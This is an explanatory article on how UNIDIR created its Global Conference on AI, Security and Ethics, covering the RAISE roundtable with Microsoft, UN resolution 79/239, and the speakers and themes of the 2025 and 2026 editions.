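# Origins of the UNIDIR Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics

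## What is UNIDIR, and where does the conference sit in its work on AI?

The Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics is a two-day meeting on what artificial intelligence means for war, peace and international security. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held the first edition (AISE25) on 27–28 March 2025 and the second (AISE26) on 18–19 June 2026, both at the Palais des Nations, the UN's seat in Geneva, and online. UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme runs the conference. UNIDIR called it "open to all" on the first edition's event page, *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025). The second edition was likewise open to registered diplomats, soldiers, company staff, academics and campaigners.

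### A research institute inside the UN

In 1978, when the General Assembly held its first special session on disarmament, the French president proposed the international research institute that became UNIDIR. According to the United Nations (1991), the institute began work in Geneva in 1980 as part of UNITAR, the UN's training and research body, and in 1982 the Assembly decided that it should be autonomous. The UN General Assembly's *Activities and operations of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2024), a resolution from December of that year, traces UNIDIR to a request member states made to the Secretary-General in December 1979 and a statute they approved in December 1984, while UNIDIR itself counts from 1980.

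UNIDIR is autonomous in that it has its own statute and board, and its budget comes almost entirely from voluntary contributions. The Secretary-General appoints the Director after consulting the board. Robin Geiss, previously a professor at the University of Glasgow, has held the post since April 2021. Under the statute, the Director hires the staff and drafts the work programme, and nobody at the institute may seek or receive instructions from a government or any other authority outside the UN. The Director may also make service arrangements with "public and private agencies", which seems broad enough to cover a partnership with a company.

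UNIDIR is still part of the UN. Its staff count as UN officials, and its Director reports to the General Assembly every year. According to UNIDIR's *Disarmament Orientation Course, August 2020* (2020), the First Committee considers the institute every five years. In this committee, member states discuss disarmament and international security and approve draft resolutions before the full Assembly votes. UNIDIR's relationship with the UN has been under discussion since the Secretary-General began the UN80 Initiative, which aims to make the UN more efficient. In UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026), Geiss offers closer "strategic alignment" with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs while upholding the autonomy in the institute's statute.

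The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters advises the Secretary-General on arms limitation and, according to UNODA's *Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters*, also serves as UNIDIR's Board of Trustees. As trustee, it reviews the work plan and budget. The Secretary-General chooses the members from all regions, and they serve in a personal capacity. UNIDIR lists fifteen members, chaired by Shorna-Kay Richards, a Jamaican ambassador. They include Rose Gottemoeller of Stanford University, Anton Khlopkov, who directs a security think tank in Moscow, and Zhihua Dong, a former Chinese consul-general.

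UNIDIR publishes research, trains diplomats, advises the people who chair UN talks and brings together people who might not otherwise meet. It has no power over states, whose governments negotiate and make the rules and can ignore its recommendations. The conference can't make rules either, so nobody at AISE25 or AISE26 could adopt a treaty, a resolution or a standard.

### What "AI in the military domain" covers

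UNIDIR repeatedly uses two terms when writing about the conference. *AI in the military domain* is the UN's term for all military uses of AI, from logistics and intelligence to command decisions and weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. A program that predicts when a truck will need spare parts falls under the first term but not the second.

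For years UN talks on military AI dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which UNIDIR's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace* (2025) calls "an important yet narrow field of application". This changed in late 2024, when the First Committee approved a draft resolution on military AI more broadly and the General Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239. In a briefing note for governments, UNIDIR quotes the Assembly's request for views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems".

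Governments had already begun that wider conversation outside the UN. Since 2023 they have held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), the latest in February 2026. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Paoli, 2025), by two UNIDIR researchers, classes REAIM as a platform for dialogue. UNIDIR supports the UN's talks and also prepares for the summits.

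### The programme behind the conference

UNIDIR had 77 full-time-equivalent posts in 2025. The Security and Technology Programme had 20.5 of them, more than any other part of the institute. Conventional arms came next with 15.5, and the programme on weapons of mass destruction had 10. According to the staffing table in the Director's report, 16 of the Security and Technology Programme's posts are individual contractor agreements, which UNIDIR offers to all its researchers. It reserves UN staff contracts for programme heads, their deputies and core institutional positions.

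The figure overstates the number of people who work on AI, because the same programme covers cybersecurity, quantum computing and other new technologies. A better estimate comes from UNIDIR's team list for its new AI centre, which has eight people, including a fellow, a research assistant and a recent graduate. Giacomo Persi Paoli headed the programme while the conference was being prepared and when the centre was launched. UNIDIR now lists his deputy, Francesca Bosco, as acting head.

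UNIDIR holds four yearly events that it calls flagships. The Outer Space Security Conference deals with threats to and from satellites and other space systems. The Cyber Stability Conference covers the security of computer networks; its 2026 edition, on 4–5 May, was part of Geneva Cyber Week, as noted in Digital Watch's *Cyber Stability Conference 2026* (2026). The Innovations Dialogue takes up a different new technology each year. The AI conference is the newest of the four, and by UNIDIR's count it drew roughly 6,500 of the nearly 9,000 people who attended the flagships in 2025, in person or online. The Security and Technology Programme organises all of them except the space conference.

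### Was AI a new subject for UNIDIR in 2025?

It was not. UNIDIR (2026) lists the theme of every Innovations Dialogue since the first, and AI appears early and often.

| Year | Theme of the Innovations Dialogue | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Digital technologies | One of several technologies |
| 2020 | Life sciences | Not the theme |
| 2021 | Deepfakes and trust | One product of AI |
| 2022 | AI disruption, peace and security | Whole event |
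| 2023 | AI on future battlefields | Whole event |
| 2024 | Quantum technologies | Not the theme |
| 2025 | Neurotechnologies | Not the theme |
| 2026 | Electromagnetic disruption | Not the theme |

Project Ploughshares' *3 Key Takeaways from the Innovations Dialogue*, an outside account, supports the first row, reporting that the 2019 meeting covered AI together with quantum computing, blockchain and the Internet of Things. The 2021 edition focused on one narrow use of AI, making fake images, sound and video, and its effect on trust between states. According to UNIDIR's *2021 Innovations Dialogue Conference Report*, nearly 1,000 people attended, online and in person.

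The 2022 and 2023 editions come much closer to AISE25. According to the agenda in UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2022* (2022), one panel in New York in October 2022 aimed to take the discussion beyond autonomous weapons to command and control, intelligence, surveillance, planning and logistics. This is roughly the scope the General Assembly set two years later. In Geneva in June 2023, speakers covered land, naval and air warfare, then cyber, space and the "cognitive" domain. The last panel that day discussed whether states need a regular institutional dialogue on AI in the military domain, and if so in what form. It included the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and officials from the United States, the United Arab Emirates, the Netherlands and South Korea (UNIDIR, 2023).

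Microsoft staff, academics and arms-control officials spoke at both events. The 2023 panels also included serving military officers, among them a Japanese colonel and a Brazilian naval commander. UNIDIR says the Innovations Dialogue has been multi-stakeholder (open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments) since its launch.

AISE25 gave AI a fixed place in UNIDIR's calendar. The Innovations Dialogue changes its subject every year, and after 2023 it moved on to other technologies, so the 2024 list of flagship events included none about AI. The 2022 and 2023 agendas consist mostly of moderated panels, and UNIDIR's announcements for them include no call for submissions. For the new conference, UNIDIR invites abstracts from anyone working on the subject and builds the programme mainly from those it accepts. Even so, the conference differs less from the 2023 event than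 the word "inaugural" might suggest.

### UNIDIR's other work on AI

The conference is the most visible of a cluster of projects, and most of the others have a more definite product.

The oldest of them is the AI Policy Portal, which UNIDIR presented on 15 May 2023 at an event recorded in *Empowering AI Policy* (2023). It is an interactive map with a profile of each of the 193 UN member states, and users can compare countries to see which have a strategy, a responsible ministry or a cooperation agreement. According to UNIDIR's *AI Policy Portal Factsheet* (2024), the entries draw on official public documents and material that governments choose to submit. A state that does not disclose its military AI policy will therefore have a thin entry, whatever it is doing in practice.

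UNIDIR has written draft guidelines to help governments that have no policy yet produce a national strategy for AI in security and defence. The Secretary-General prompted this work by urging states to develop such strategies in his New Agenda for Peace, a policy brief on collective security. According to the *Guidelines for the development of national strategies on AI in security*, UNIDIR planned to launch them at a side event of the First Committee and invited comments from states and others. The institute still called them a draft in June 2026.

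The Women in AI Fellowship trains women diplomats in the technical, legal and policy aspects of AI each year in Geneva. More than 250 people from 90 states applied in 2025, which UNIDIR reports as an increase of 150 per cent.

UNIDIR also helps prepare for the REAIM summits. It held five regional consultations in 2024 before the second summit, according to UNIDIR's *A Landmark Forum for AI Governance in Security and Defence*, and in 2025 it held more in Europe, Latin America, Africa and the Middle East before the third. These meetings let governments discuss military AI with their neighbours before each summit.

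In July 2025, a little over three months after AISE25, the programme published the road map on military AI quoted above. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, sets out what the "military domain" includes, surveys the uses of AI within it and the opportunities and problems these bring, and ends with ten steps towards national and international governance. UNIDIR, which was also helping states to form their views, submitted the text to the UN as its own contribution under resolution 79/239.

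In the last project, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) are developing a framework of responsible behaviour for companies whose AI ends up in military use. The framework aims to translate existing international law and norms into measures a company can carry out (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR launched a proposed version at the February 2026 REAIM summit and said in its outlook for the year that it would run a programme of work to develop it. The framework is voluntary, so its effect will depend on whether firms with defence contracts adopt it.

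### The Centre of Excellence

On 17 June 2026, the day before AISE26 opened, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security to bring most of this work together. UNIDIR, Switzerland and Pakistan co-hosted a briefing beforehand, according to Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy* (2026). The Centre has three "pillars": knowledge (research and foresight), dialogue (meetings between governments, companies, academics and civil society) and action (training, guidance and toolkits).

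Geiss and Persi Paoli, both UNIDIR officials, gave their reasons in the institute's own interview with them, *A new home for AI governance* (2026). Geiss is concerned about the cumulative effect of AI as it enters military systems, cyber operations, critical infrastructure and the information environment all at once. He said that many people are working on rules, but in separate tracks (arms control, human rights, development, digital policy) that are poorly connected. He also gave timing as a reason, because Geneva was about to host one meeting on military AI and another on AI governance in general.

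Persi Paoli argued that most AI forums deal with innovation, growth, digital governance or rights and leave military questions to specialised settings, while much of the best practice in testing, safety and risk management is developing outside the security field. He wants the Centre to bring that practice into the field. The Centre's first research topics include agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and it plans an AI security lexicon so that people from different fields use terms the same way.

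It is reasonable to doubt that another forum will solve the problem of having too many disconnected ones. Geiss replies that he wants better coordination and has no single framework in mind. UNIDIR adds on the Centre's page that the Centre will complement existing initiatives, chiefly by keeping work going between summits and UN processes that have an end date. That is plausible, and a permanent institute is well placed to do it. But much of the Centre is existing work under a new name. All eight members of its team also belong to the Security and Technology Programme, and Geiss said that the Centre "consolidates and scales" what UNIDIR was already doing. The new parts are an advisory council, a consultative forum that outsiders can join, and the planned publications.

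The Centre's launch, nearly fifteen months after AISE25, also changed how UNIDIR describes the conference's place in the institute. In 2025 UNIDIR presented AISE25 as part of the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), the expert group it had launched with Microsoft a year earlier. UNIDIR's announcement for the second edition, *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026), describes the conference as "building on" the Roundtable's work and does not mention Microsoft. The conference's current page keeps that phrase and adds that the event "forms part of the broader work" of the Centre. UNIDIR's website menu now lists the conference and RAISE side by side under the Centre, together with the industry framework and the AI Policy Portal.

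## Why did UNIDIR create the conference?

UNIDIR gives three reasons for creating the conference: governments were discussing military AI too narrowly, lawyers and engineers were discussing it separately, and companies held much of the knowledge that governments needed.

### The gap UNIDIR saw

Outside researchers agree that the discussion was narrow. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Palayer and Bruun (2025) describe a decade of talks that dealt mostly with autonomous weapons and widened only from 2023.

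Scholars from Queen Mary University of London, the Asser Institute and two other institutions offered a partial explanation in a submission to the United Nations, which appears in its *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). When software only recommends a target, a person still reviews the recommendation, so the software seems to meet the common demand for human control and attracts less scrutiny. The scholars pointed out that states had debated autonomous weapons for ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particular types of weapon, but had no comparable forum for decision-support software.

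The split between lawyers and engineers is harder to check. In its June 2026 account of the conference's origins, UNIDIR wrote that people usually discussed military AI "at either end of the spectrum", as a question of international law and norms or as one of technical design and corporate governance. UNIDIR's own events don't fit this description very well, since its Innovations Dialogues of 2022 and 2023 had already brought together company staff and arms-control officials. UNIDIR also wrote the account more than a year after AISE25, so it is better evidence of how UNIDIR explains the conference now than of what its staff thought in 2024.

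UNIDIR's policy brief *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) had already said that much of the research, development and investment takes place in the private sector, and argued that rules need input from companies and other outsiders to be feasible. Companies also have information that would be useful to a diplomat deciding how much testing to ask for. At AISE25, for example, David Sully, who runs the London AI company Advai, said that he sees AI systems fail "all the time" and that making them go wrong is easier than people sometimes think (Global Issues, *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'*, 2025).

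Afina and Persi Paoli also cited the Secretary-General, who in July 2023 had urged states to involve industry, academia and civil society in writing rules for military AI. They concluded that the world needed an independent, neutral and trusted platform for this. Persi Paoli's own programme was already running one.

### The launch of RAISE

UNIDIR and Microsoft launched that platform, RAISE, in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy. According to *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024), UNIDIR's web summary of the brief, most participants came from industry and the research community. A few government representatives also took part because the second REAIM summit was due in Seoul that September.

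Participants in the meeting were to review how AI was already being used in security and defence across different regions and sectors, and then choose priority areas in which RAISE could develop guidance and recommendations. UNIDIR planned RAISE as a multi-year project. The project started with the military domain because the REAIM summits and a United States declaration on responsible military AI had built momentum there, with plans to add national, environmental and human security later.

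UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists 26 members and notes that some others have chosen not to be listed. Two work for UNIDIR and two for Microsoft. The rest include researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the Diplomatic Academy of Russia and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and an official from Kenya's Ministry of Defence. UNIDIR adds that taking part doesn't commit anyone to a position on security and defence. The list doesn't show which members were at Bellagio.

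The members come from an impressive range of countries but a less impressive range of companies. Six work at companies, including Fujitsu's defence business, Hitachi America and two small British firms. Microsoft is the only large American AI developer among these companies. Governments may also be more involved than the listed affiliations suggest. Pak Shun Ng is listed as a researcher at a Singapore university, but AISE25's programme gives his affiliation as Singapore's Ministry of Defence.

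### The six priority themes

The participants in the Bellagio meeting settled on six themes. Afina and Persi Paoli explain them in the brief and propose steps under each.

| Theme | What it covers | One of the proposed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | States use terms such as "autonomy" and "control" differently and are unlikely to agree on universal definitions. | A lexicon showing how different states use the terms |
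| Trust-building | States need reasons to trust each other, the technology, and the people who make and use it. | "Red lines" that rest on evidence |
| The human element | People influence a system at every stage, from the design of its interface to a commander's decision to use it. | A study of human influence across different systems |
| Data practices | Biased or unsuitable data can make a system unreliable and its use unlawful. | Standards for data that others can verify |
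| Life cycle management | Safeguards have to cover a system from its design to its disposal. | Guidelines for buying military AI |
| Destabilization | AI could feed arms races, proliferation, hybrid warfare and disinformation. | A study of the causes and possible responses |

Some examples in the brief show why UNIDIR wanted both lawyers and engineers at the conference. Under data practices, Afina and Persi Paoli note that carrying a weapon means different things in different cultures. A system that treats it as a sign of hostility could therefore misjudge who is a lawful target. An engineer or a lawyer working alone may not know both the law on targeting and the data the system learned from.

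Legal review raises a similar problem. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether a new weapon would break international law. An AI system's behaviour can change after that review, so the brief recommends repeating it during the system's life. Afina and Persi Paoli also think people have neglected what happens when a military retires a system. Without rules, an owner might pass on old technology irresponsibly, and the next user might not know how its earlier use affects its behaviour.

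None of the brief's thirty recommendations is for an annual public conference. Several are for more dialogue between governments, companies and researchers, which a conference could provide, but the tasks specifically for UNIDIR are mostly research, including the lexicon, a taxonomy of risks and a survey of where states agree and disagree. UNIDIR was still planning a lexicon when it launched its Centre of Excellence in June 2026.

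### From Seoul to New York

RAISE held its second meeting in Seoul on 4–6 September 2024. According to UNIDIR's announcement, *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2024), members were to examine current approaches to AI in security and defence, apply the six themes to them, and decide RAISE's direction and workplan for the following months. The announcement doesn't mention a larger conference, although the workplan discussion would have been a natural time to propose one.

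UNIDIR timed the meeting to end just before the REAIM summit, held in the same city on 9–10 September. At the summit, UNIDIR and Microsoft hosted a session that brought the six themes to a wider audience, six months after Bellagio.

UNIDIR and Microsoft next presented RAISE to First Committee delegates during a lunchtime event at UN headquarters in New York on 24 October. The speakers were Afina, Persi Paoli, Microsoft's Michael Karimian, an official from the UN disarmament office, a Dutch diplomat and Jamal Mohamed Hassan, the RAISE member from Kenya's Ministry of Defence. UNIDIR's *The roundtable for AI, security and ethics* (2024) says RAISE could be a "complement and support" to talks between governments.

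Military AI was already on the Committee's agenda. Eight days earlier, 22 states had sponsored a draft resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). Two of the six speakers at UNIDIR's event came from the governments of Kenya and the Netherlands, which were among the sponsors.

### Resolution 79/239

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, tabled the draft resolution on AI in the military domain. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* traces the text to those summits. The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence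 in Military Domain*. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December as resolution 79/239, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

The resolution's scope was new. The Assembly had passed resolutions on autonomous weapons and on peaceful uses of AI, but it had not taken up military AI as a whole before 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. *Benchmark I*, UNIDIR's 2026 review of AISE25 by Afina and Mannsperger, calls the resolution a landmark for that reason. The resolution covers military AI from before the design stage through decommissioning, but not civilian AI.

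In the resolution, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and encouraged states to keep assessing the consequences, but it didn't ban or restrict any use of AI. Most concretely, it instructed the Secretary-General to ask governments for their views on the opportunities and risks and report back at the next session. He was also to invite views from regional organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry.

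The resolution required the Secretary-General to summarise what governments sent him, but only to reproduce contributions from other groups, such as companies and campaigners, in an annex. These groups therefore had no assurance that diplomats would read their submissions. A conference gave them a chance to speak to diplomats directly.

In another paragraph, which comes close to describing such a conference, the Assembly encouraged UN bodies to use voluntary contributions to spread knowledge about military AI, "such as by convening a series of exchanges on this topic". UNIDIR receives voluntary contributions and was about to start an annual meeting on the subject. Yet its announcements for AISE25 mention the request for views but not this paragraph.

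### Why March 2025 was a useful date

The UN disarmament office wrote to governments on 12 February 2025 and sent a letter, UNODA (2025), to civil society, scientists and industry the next day. All contributions were due on 11 April, two weeks after AISE25 closed, which left a little time to use arguments heard in Geneva. Non-governmental contributors shared a limit of 30,000 words in the report's annex, and the office would post late contributions on its website but not add them to the report. UNIDIR submitted its own contribution on the last day.

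The Secretary-General published his report (A/80/78) on 5 June. By the deadline, 31 states and the European Union had replied, as well as twelve contributors from civil society and three from the scientific community, including UNIDIR. Microsoft was the only company to reply in time. It cited RAISE among the existing initiatives it considered relevant to governing military AI. (The report dates Microsoft's reply May 2024, seven months before the resolution existed, which must be a mistake.) The response from companies was poor given how much UNIDIR had emphasized the private sector's knowledge, and AISE25 evidently didn't persuade many others to reply.

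The Secretary-General observed in his report that states had so far considered military AI mostly outside the UN. He called the resolution and the report "notable first steps" in changing this and recommended that states set up a dedicated process open to all of them. Several governments wanted a new UN working group for this, but others thought it was too early for one.

### When did UNIDIR plan the conference?

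UNIDIR hasn't publicly said when it decided to create the conference. On the original event page, it wrote that it "is launching" the conference and described the First Committee's approval of the draft resolution as the most recent international step. UNIDIR therefore most likely wrote the text between the Committee's vote on 6 November and the Assembly's on 24 December, and had decided on the conference by then, perhaps after RAISE members discussed their workplan in Seoul.

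This inference isn't certain, because an article UNIDIR published after AISE25 still described the resolution as one that the First Committee had approved, months after the full Assembly had adopted it. UNIDIR could have made the same mistake on the event page in January. But other details suggest that the page was an early draft. It divides the programme into an academic day and a policy day, doesn't mention the six themes, and lists the agenda and registration details as still to come.

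If UNIDIR had made its decision by December, it can't have chosen the date to fit a deadline that the UN announced only in February. But it could have guessed that the UN would have to collect views in the first half of 2025, because the Assembly wanted the report for the session opening that September. UNIDIR probably aimed for that period and was somewhat lucky that the conference fell two weeks before the deadline.

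### Which explanation fits best?

The UN process explains the timing of AISE25 better than it explains why UNIDIR created an annual event. The request for views was a single exercise with a deadline, but UNIDIR had already promised an annual "flagship event" on the original page. UNIDIR has still continued to follow the UN calendar. The Assembly's next resolution on the subject, 80/58, led to informal exchanges between states in Geneva in June 2026, and UNIDIR (2026) scheduled AISE26 directly after them.

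RAISE explains the conference's content, since UNIDIR arranged most of AISE25's agenda around the six themes. Bellagio also gave UNIDIR a partner and a network of possible speakers well before the resolution existed. But RAISE doesn't explain the change of scale. Although Afina and Persi Paoli had written that UNIDIR wanted to reach more people, a group with 26 public members could have done that through publications and small meetings.

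UNIDIR's ambition helps to explain why it chose a large public event. In the Director's report published in July 2025, UNIDIR said it "has become a leader" in shaping the governance of AI, and called RAISE the UN system's first multi-stakeholder platform on AI in defence and security. It added that it had built on its role in the first two REAIM summits and "hosted its own" conference. A year later, UNIDIR told the Assembly that it had "consolidated its leadership" on AI in security and defence by convening AISE25.

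Directors write these reports for member states and donors, so they present the year's events as successes. A claim of leadership made after a well-attended conference doesn't prove that leadership was the original aim. But UNIDIR promised an annual flagship conference before the first one had taken place, which suggests that it wanted a lasting position in the field from the start.

The most plausible account combines all of these explanations. By late 2024 UNIDIR had the themes and contacts from RAISE, and the First Committee vote had shown that nearly all governments were willing to discuss military AI at the UN. UNIDIR could expect demand for an open meeting, and it wanted to be the one to hold it.

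## What was the conference meant to do, and what do its first two editions show?

UNIDIR's wording of the conference's aims varies slightly from page to page, but the aims are stable. UNIDIR says on its overview page, *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics*, that it wants to "bridge technical and policy communities", give a platform to under-represented views, encourage dialogue across geopolitical divides and turn discussion into action. When it introduced AISE25, UNIDIR also said the conference would support existing international efforts, including those at the UN.

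UNIDIR set no targets for the conference, so an outsider has to judge by who spoke, what they said and whether anyone used it afterwards.

### The call for abstracts and the programme

For AISE25, UNIDIR received more than 245 abstracts from authors of 53 nationalities. Five outside reviewers helped to assess them: Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Calum Inverarity of the Open Data Institute, Michael Karimian of Microsoft, Major Jamal Mohamed Hassan of Kenya's defence ministry, and Magdalena Pacholska. Afina and Mannsperger note that the five did so in an independent capacity.

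Speakers give either a lightning talk of five to ten minutes or a "deep dive" of about half an hour. UNIDIR also holds panels, on-stage interviews and a poster exhibition outside the conference room. AISE25 had room for only 18 talks, so fewer than one in ten abstracts could have led to a talk.

| | AISE25 | AISE26 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The six RAISE themes | A technology day and a governance day |
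| Deep dives | 12 | 13 |
| Lightning talks | 6 | 16 |
| Diplomats on the closing panels | Six ambassadors | Three ambassadors and three other diplomats |
| Speakers listed as US government officials | None | None |

In 2026 UNIDIR added five-minute lightning talks, which made room for more speakers but gave them hardly enough time to defend a claim. It also added demonstrations and a crowdsourcing exercise. Phaedra Boinodiris of IBM ran the exercise during the lunch breaks, then led a session on requirements for governing military AI.

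UNIDIR counted more than 500 participants in Geneva and another 6,000 online at AISE25, its best-attended event up to then. The Director's report doesn't define online participation, so the 6,000 may include people who watched for only a few minutes.

UNIDIR claims that AISE26 "reached over 320,000 people worldwide" but doesn't define "reached". The Director's report uses the same word for social media campaigns, so the figure may include people who only saw a post. The figure can't show whether attendance rose or fell.

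### Did engineers and diplomats meet?

Both spoke, and the best record of what they said is the AISE Markers series, three reports that UNIDIR published in 2026, more than a year after AISE25. *Benchmark I* covers governance, *Benchmark II* technology and *Benchmark III* practical uses. UNIDIR staff wrote the reports, so they are the institute's summary and not an agreed text, but their footnotes attribute most points to a named speaker.

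Some talks gave diplomats facts they would need to write sensible rules. Jeroen van der Vlugt of the Dutch defence ministry described Goalkeeper, a gun system on Dutch warships that can target incoming missiles largely by itself. It has existed for almost 25 years and runs on an optimization algorithm, not AI, so a rule that covered only AI would not apply to it.

Van der Vlugt also said that tens of thousands of Dutch military personnel had begun using public chatbots not designed for sensitive information. The ministry responded by building a version cut off from the internet. Afina and Mannsperger point out in *Benchmark II* that the staff had adopted the technology before there was a policy on it.

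The agendas can't show whether the two groups listened to each other. In both years most of the diplomats spoke on the last afternoon, and there is no record of how many had sat through the technical sessions. The 2026 split into a technology day and a governance day also seems odd for an event meant to join the two, since participants could easily attend only the day on the subject they already knew. UNIDIR mixed the days somewhat, with a talk on humanitarian law on the first and company staff on the second.

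### One theme over two years: life cycle management

Life cycle management was one of the six themes from Bellagio. At AISE25 it had a session of almost two and a half hours, with four deep dives.

Drew opened the session by noting that there is no agreed definition of the AI life cycle. Companies, campaigners and international bodies would each list different stages. Two governments could therefore both promise to test AI "throughout the life cycle" but mean different things, or leave a stage that nobody is responsible for.

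Ben Fawcett of Advai then distinguished three kinds of testing. Reliability tests check whether a system performs as its maker claims. Robustness tests check whether it still works on inputs unlike its training data, such as a landscape under snow or after shelling. Security tests check whether an enemy can fool it. A system can pass one kind and fail another, and each needs different expertise.

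*Benchmark II* compares development to bridge building, where engineers apply what they know at every step rather than build the bridge and then find out whether it stands. A developer who leaves testing to the end has almost no time to fix the problems it reveals.

Drexx Laggui, from a Philippine cybercrime agency, discussed how to investigate after something goes wrong. An investigator would want the purchase documents, test results, training data and source code. Much of this may be secret, and the operating logs can be too long for people to read without help from another AI system. Laggui argued that developers have to make a system explainable from the start if anyone is to hold its users to account later.

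Jane Pinelis and Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory distinguished two terms that people often confuse. "Responsible AI" is a set of requirements, while "AI assurance" is the process of measuring whether a system meets them. Assurance makes it possible to check whether a system follows responsible AI principles, but without those principles, assurance could certify that a system meets a harmful specification.

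All this is more precise than the 2024 brief, which mostly listed topics for later work. There was little progress, however, on how to dispose of systems. Afina and Mannsperger conclude that the end of a system's life has received by far the least attention, although a retired system may still hold sensitive data and records of past attacks that a court might need. Afina and Persi Paoli made much the same complaint two years earlier.

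AISE26 had no session on the life cycle, though Bandana Kaur of HackWitHer had five minutes on a life cycle model for testing AI against attack. Fawcett returned with a deep dive on how defence ministries evaluate and buy AI, which follows up a question from *Benchmark II* about turning tests into purchasing standards. No title on the programme mentions retiring a system.

The UN's own meeting that week covered the theme more fully. Its agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), gives the life cycle three sessions totalling four and a half hours, including questions on when and how to withdraw a system from service. UNODA took the list of stages from the General Assembly's resolutions, so the overlap with UNIDIR's conference doesn't show that the conference had any effect on the agenda.

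### Who spoke?

The conference did well at including China and Russia. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, spoke in both years, as did Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy also spoke twice. In 2026 a Russian diplomat, Denis Zhuikov, joined a closing panel with colleagues from Brazil and Egypt. Ambassadors from France and South Korea took part in both years.

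Neither agenda lists anyone as a US government official, although some may have been in the audience. The Americans who spoke came from universities, think tanks, laboratories and companies. One of them, R. David Edelman of MIT and the Brookings Institution, joined Xiao in a 2026 session on norms for the United States and China. Such unofficial contact can be useful. *Benchmark III*, by Afina and Mannsperger, reports that Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University told AISE25 that academic dialogues had contributed to the two countries' 2024 agreement to keep nuclear weapons decisions under human control.

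UNIDIR can hardly be blamed for the absence of the United States, which also stayed away from the UN exchanges that week. The absence is still a serious gap, because US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

The UN sorts its members into five regional groups, which offer a rough test of whether the conference met its aim of including under-represented views. Speakers came from all five groups in both years, though some groups were barely represented. At AISE25, Kozyulin was the only speaker whose listed institution is in the Eastern European group. Neither agenda lists a Ukrainian ministry, company or university, which is notable because both sides have used so much military AI in the war there.

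African speakers were more prominent at the second edition. Those at the first, in 2025, included a Nigerian naval officer and Moses Khanyile, who heads a defence AI unit at Stellenbosch University in South Africa. In 2026 Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, was interviewed for half an hour, and a speaker from Nigeria's state arms manufacturer shared a deep-dive session. Four other speakers from African institutions had five minutes each.

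Latin America had much less representation, with only one speaker each year who had a plainly Latin American affiliation: Francisco Rodríguez of FLACSO Ecuador, a research institute, in 2025 and the Brazilian diplomat in 2026. Small island states also had one speaker each year. In 2025, Jason Dass, from the attorney general's office of Trinidad and Tobago, asked whether a domestic court could accept evidence from facial recognition, a question that a conference of large military powers might never raise. In 2026, Ashlie Robinson of the Jamaica Artificial Intelligence Association had a half-hour slot to discuss the risks to small islands when the governance of military AI fails.

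More arms companies came to the second edition, AISE26. The first edition had Advai and Comand AI, both small firms, alongside Microsoft and Google. The second added the German military AI and drone maker Helsing, the Norwegian arms manufacturer Kongsberg, and Palantir, the American company behind Maven.

The format affected how much scrutiny companies faced. Helsing and Kongsberg sat on a panel with an official from the UN human rights office. Palantir gave a half-hour demonstration called "Building blocks for AI Governance", for which the agenda lists no respondent. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, don't appear on either agenda.

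### Where the speakers agreed and disagreed

Afina and Mannsperger report broad agreement at AISE25 that AI is developing faster than governments can make rules for it. Speakers also wanted more precise language. Xiao said that a single Chinese term covers both "AI safety" and "AI security", which had caused lasting confusion in talks between Chinese and American experts.

Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry objected to training programmes that teach governments only about risks. Ng said that such programmes, some of which lean towards bans, leave states badly placed to make their own decisions. Singapore wants governments to be able to assess the benefits too, using their own experts. A campaigner for a ban might reply that states already hear plenty about benefits from the companies selling the systems.

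Shen complained about export controls, which China sees as an attempt to contain its development. He argued that they destroy trust between the major powers, and that without trust each country will build AI alone and with no shared rules.

A five-minute talk by Joon Baek of Columbia University shows why this dispute matters. Unlike nuclear tests, AI leaves no physical traces that other countries can detect. Baek thought computer chips offered the most practical way to check compliance, because they have serial numbers, come from a few manufacturers and already fall under export controls. This approach therefore depends partly on the controls that China resents. Baek also said that trust has to come before verification, which makes the problem harder.

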